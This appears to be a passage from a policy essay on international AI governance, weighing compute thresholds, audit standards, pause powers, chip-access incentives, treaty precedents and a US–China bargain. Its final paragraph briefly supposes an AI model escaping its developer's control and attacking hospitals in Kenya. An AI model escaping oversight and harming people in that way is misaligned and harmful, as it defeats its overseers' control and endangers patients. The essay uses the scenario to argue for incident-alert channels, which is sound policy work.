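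The threshold is hard to choose. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. A low threshold would catch many models that pose no unusual danger, while a high one could miss an efficient model that does. Some researchers want to revise the threshold every couple of months, which is far too often for treaty amendments, so the parties would have to let a technical body make the revisions.

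Combining three audits is sensible, because tests of the model alone can't establish that it is safe. But someone has to decide what happens when the results are unclear. The researcher Luca Righetti suggests tests that would clearly persuade policymakers of a danger, such as a trial of whether non-experts can build a biological weapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove that a model is safe. Most training would continue under Righetti's approach until someone produced strong evidence against it, while Miotti and Wasil's might stop most frontier training, since nobody yet knows how to supply the proof. A government would need to know which standard it was accepting before giving anyone the power to order a pause.

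The power to pause is also what the Trump administration would object to most, because it would let foreign officials help stop an American company's work. In a milder version, each national institute would audit its own country's developers against shared criteria, and that country's government would decide whether to pause their work. The United States might one day accept that, but it could then ignore a bad audit.

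Incentives might change a reluctant government's mind, and the most common suggestion is access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that only countries with certified AI regulation be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This could work on countries that depend on imports, but not on the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and whose government already controls their export. It may also be becoming less effective on China. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips they could still buy, as China builds up its own production.

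The Chemical Weapons Convention is better evidence that the United States can accept outside inspection. The treaty sends international inspectors into commercial chemical plants, and the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997, five days before it was due to take effect with or without the United States. That deadline helped, as did the treaty's restrictions on trade in some chemicals with countries outside it and lobbying by the American chemical industry, which wanted to protect its exports. Rival countries would also have to admit inspectors. Congress then limited the risk by allowing the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

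An AI coalition could recreate some of these conditions. It can start without the United States and favour tested models in its own markets, and several American developers already support outside checks. But President Clinton wanted the chemical weapons treaty, while President Trump has rejected international control of AI. A frontier model is also a far more valuable secret than most of what inspectors would see in a chemical plant. These incentives are therefore unlikely to work before 2029, and afterwards they would probably work only if China accepted the same inspections.

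### Whether a US–China bargain should come first

The main argument for starting with the two leading powers is that most of the risk lies there. By the earlier rough calculation, a safeguard that halved the risk in those two countries would cut the total by 45%, compared with 5% if every other country adopted it without them. Two governments can also agree faster than 190, and neither is likely to restrain its developers while it expects the other to race ahead. Asia Society hopes that a bilateral dialogue could eventually become the foundation of a global organisation.

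Fear of losing market access can bring countries into an agreement they did not write, as happened with bank regulation. American and British regulators agreed on common capital rules in January 1987. Japan and other countries accepted a version by July 1988, partly because they feared losing access to New York and London. The political scientists Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors later argued that American officials had designed the rules to shift costs onto foreign banks, especially Japanese ones.

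An AI bargain between Washington and Beijing would probably include little about jobs, energy or poorer countries' access to AI. It could even make access worse if the two agreed to keep their best models to themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers some reassurance, since the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the main draft, but other states succeeded in adding a duty to negotiate on disarmament. Many of those states complain that the nuclear powers have neglected that duty ever since.

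When a reporter asked whether the dialogue marked a shift in China's approach to global governance, the foreign ministry repeated its usual support for the UN (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). The coalition can ask Beijing to act on that support by sharing what the two sides agree about incidents.

The argument for putting a US–China bargain first is convincing when the goal is to contain the most dangerous models, because containment cannot work without both countries. It is much weaker as a reason for everyone else to wait, because the existing deal contains no safeguard yet and the next trade dispute could end the talks. The United States tightened its limits on China's access to AI chips the same week as the Shenzhen meeting.

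The coalition should therefore go ahead with its own incident reports and offer its definition of a serious incident to both powers, which still lack one. It should also ask them to pass on any alert that concerns a third country. If an American model escaped its developer's control and started attacking hospitals in Kenya, a channel between Washington and Beijing would not help the hospitals unless someone also alerted the Kenyan government.
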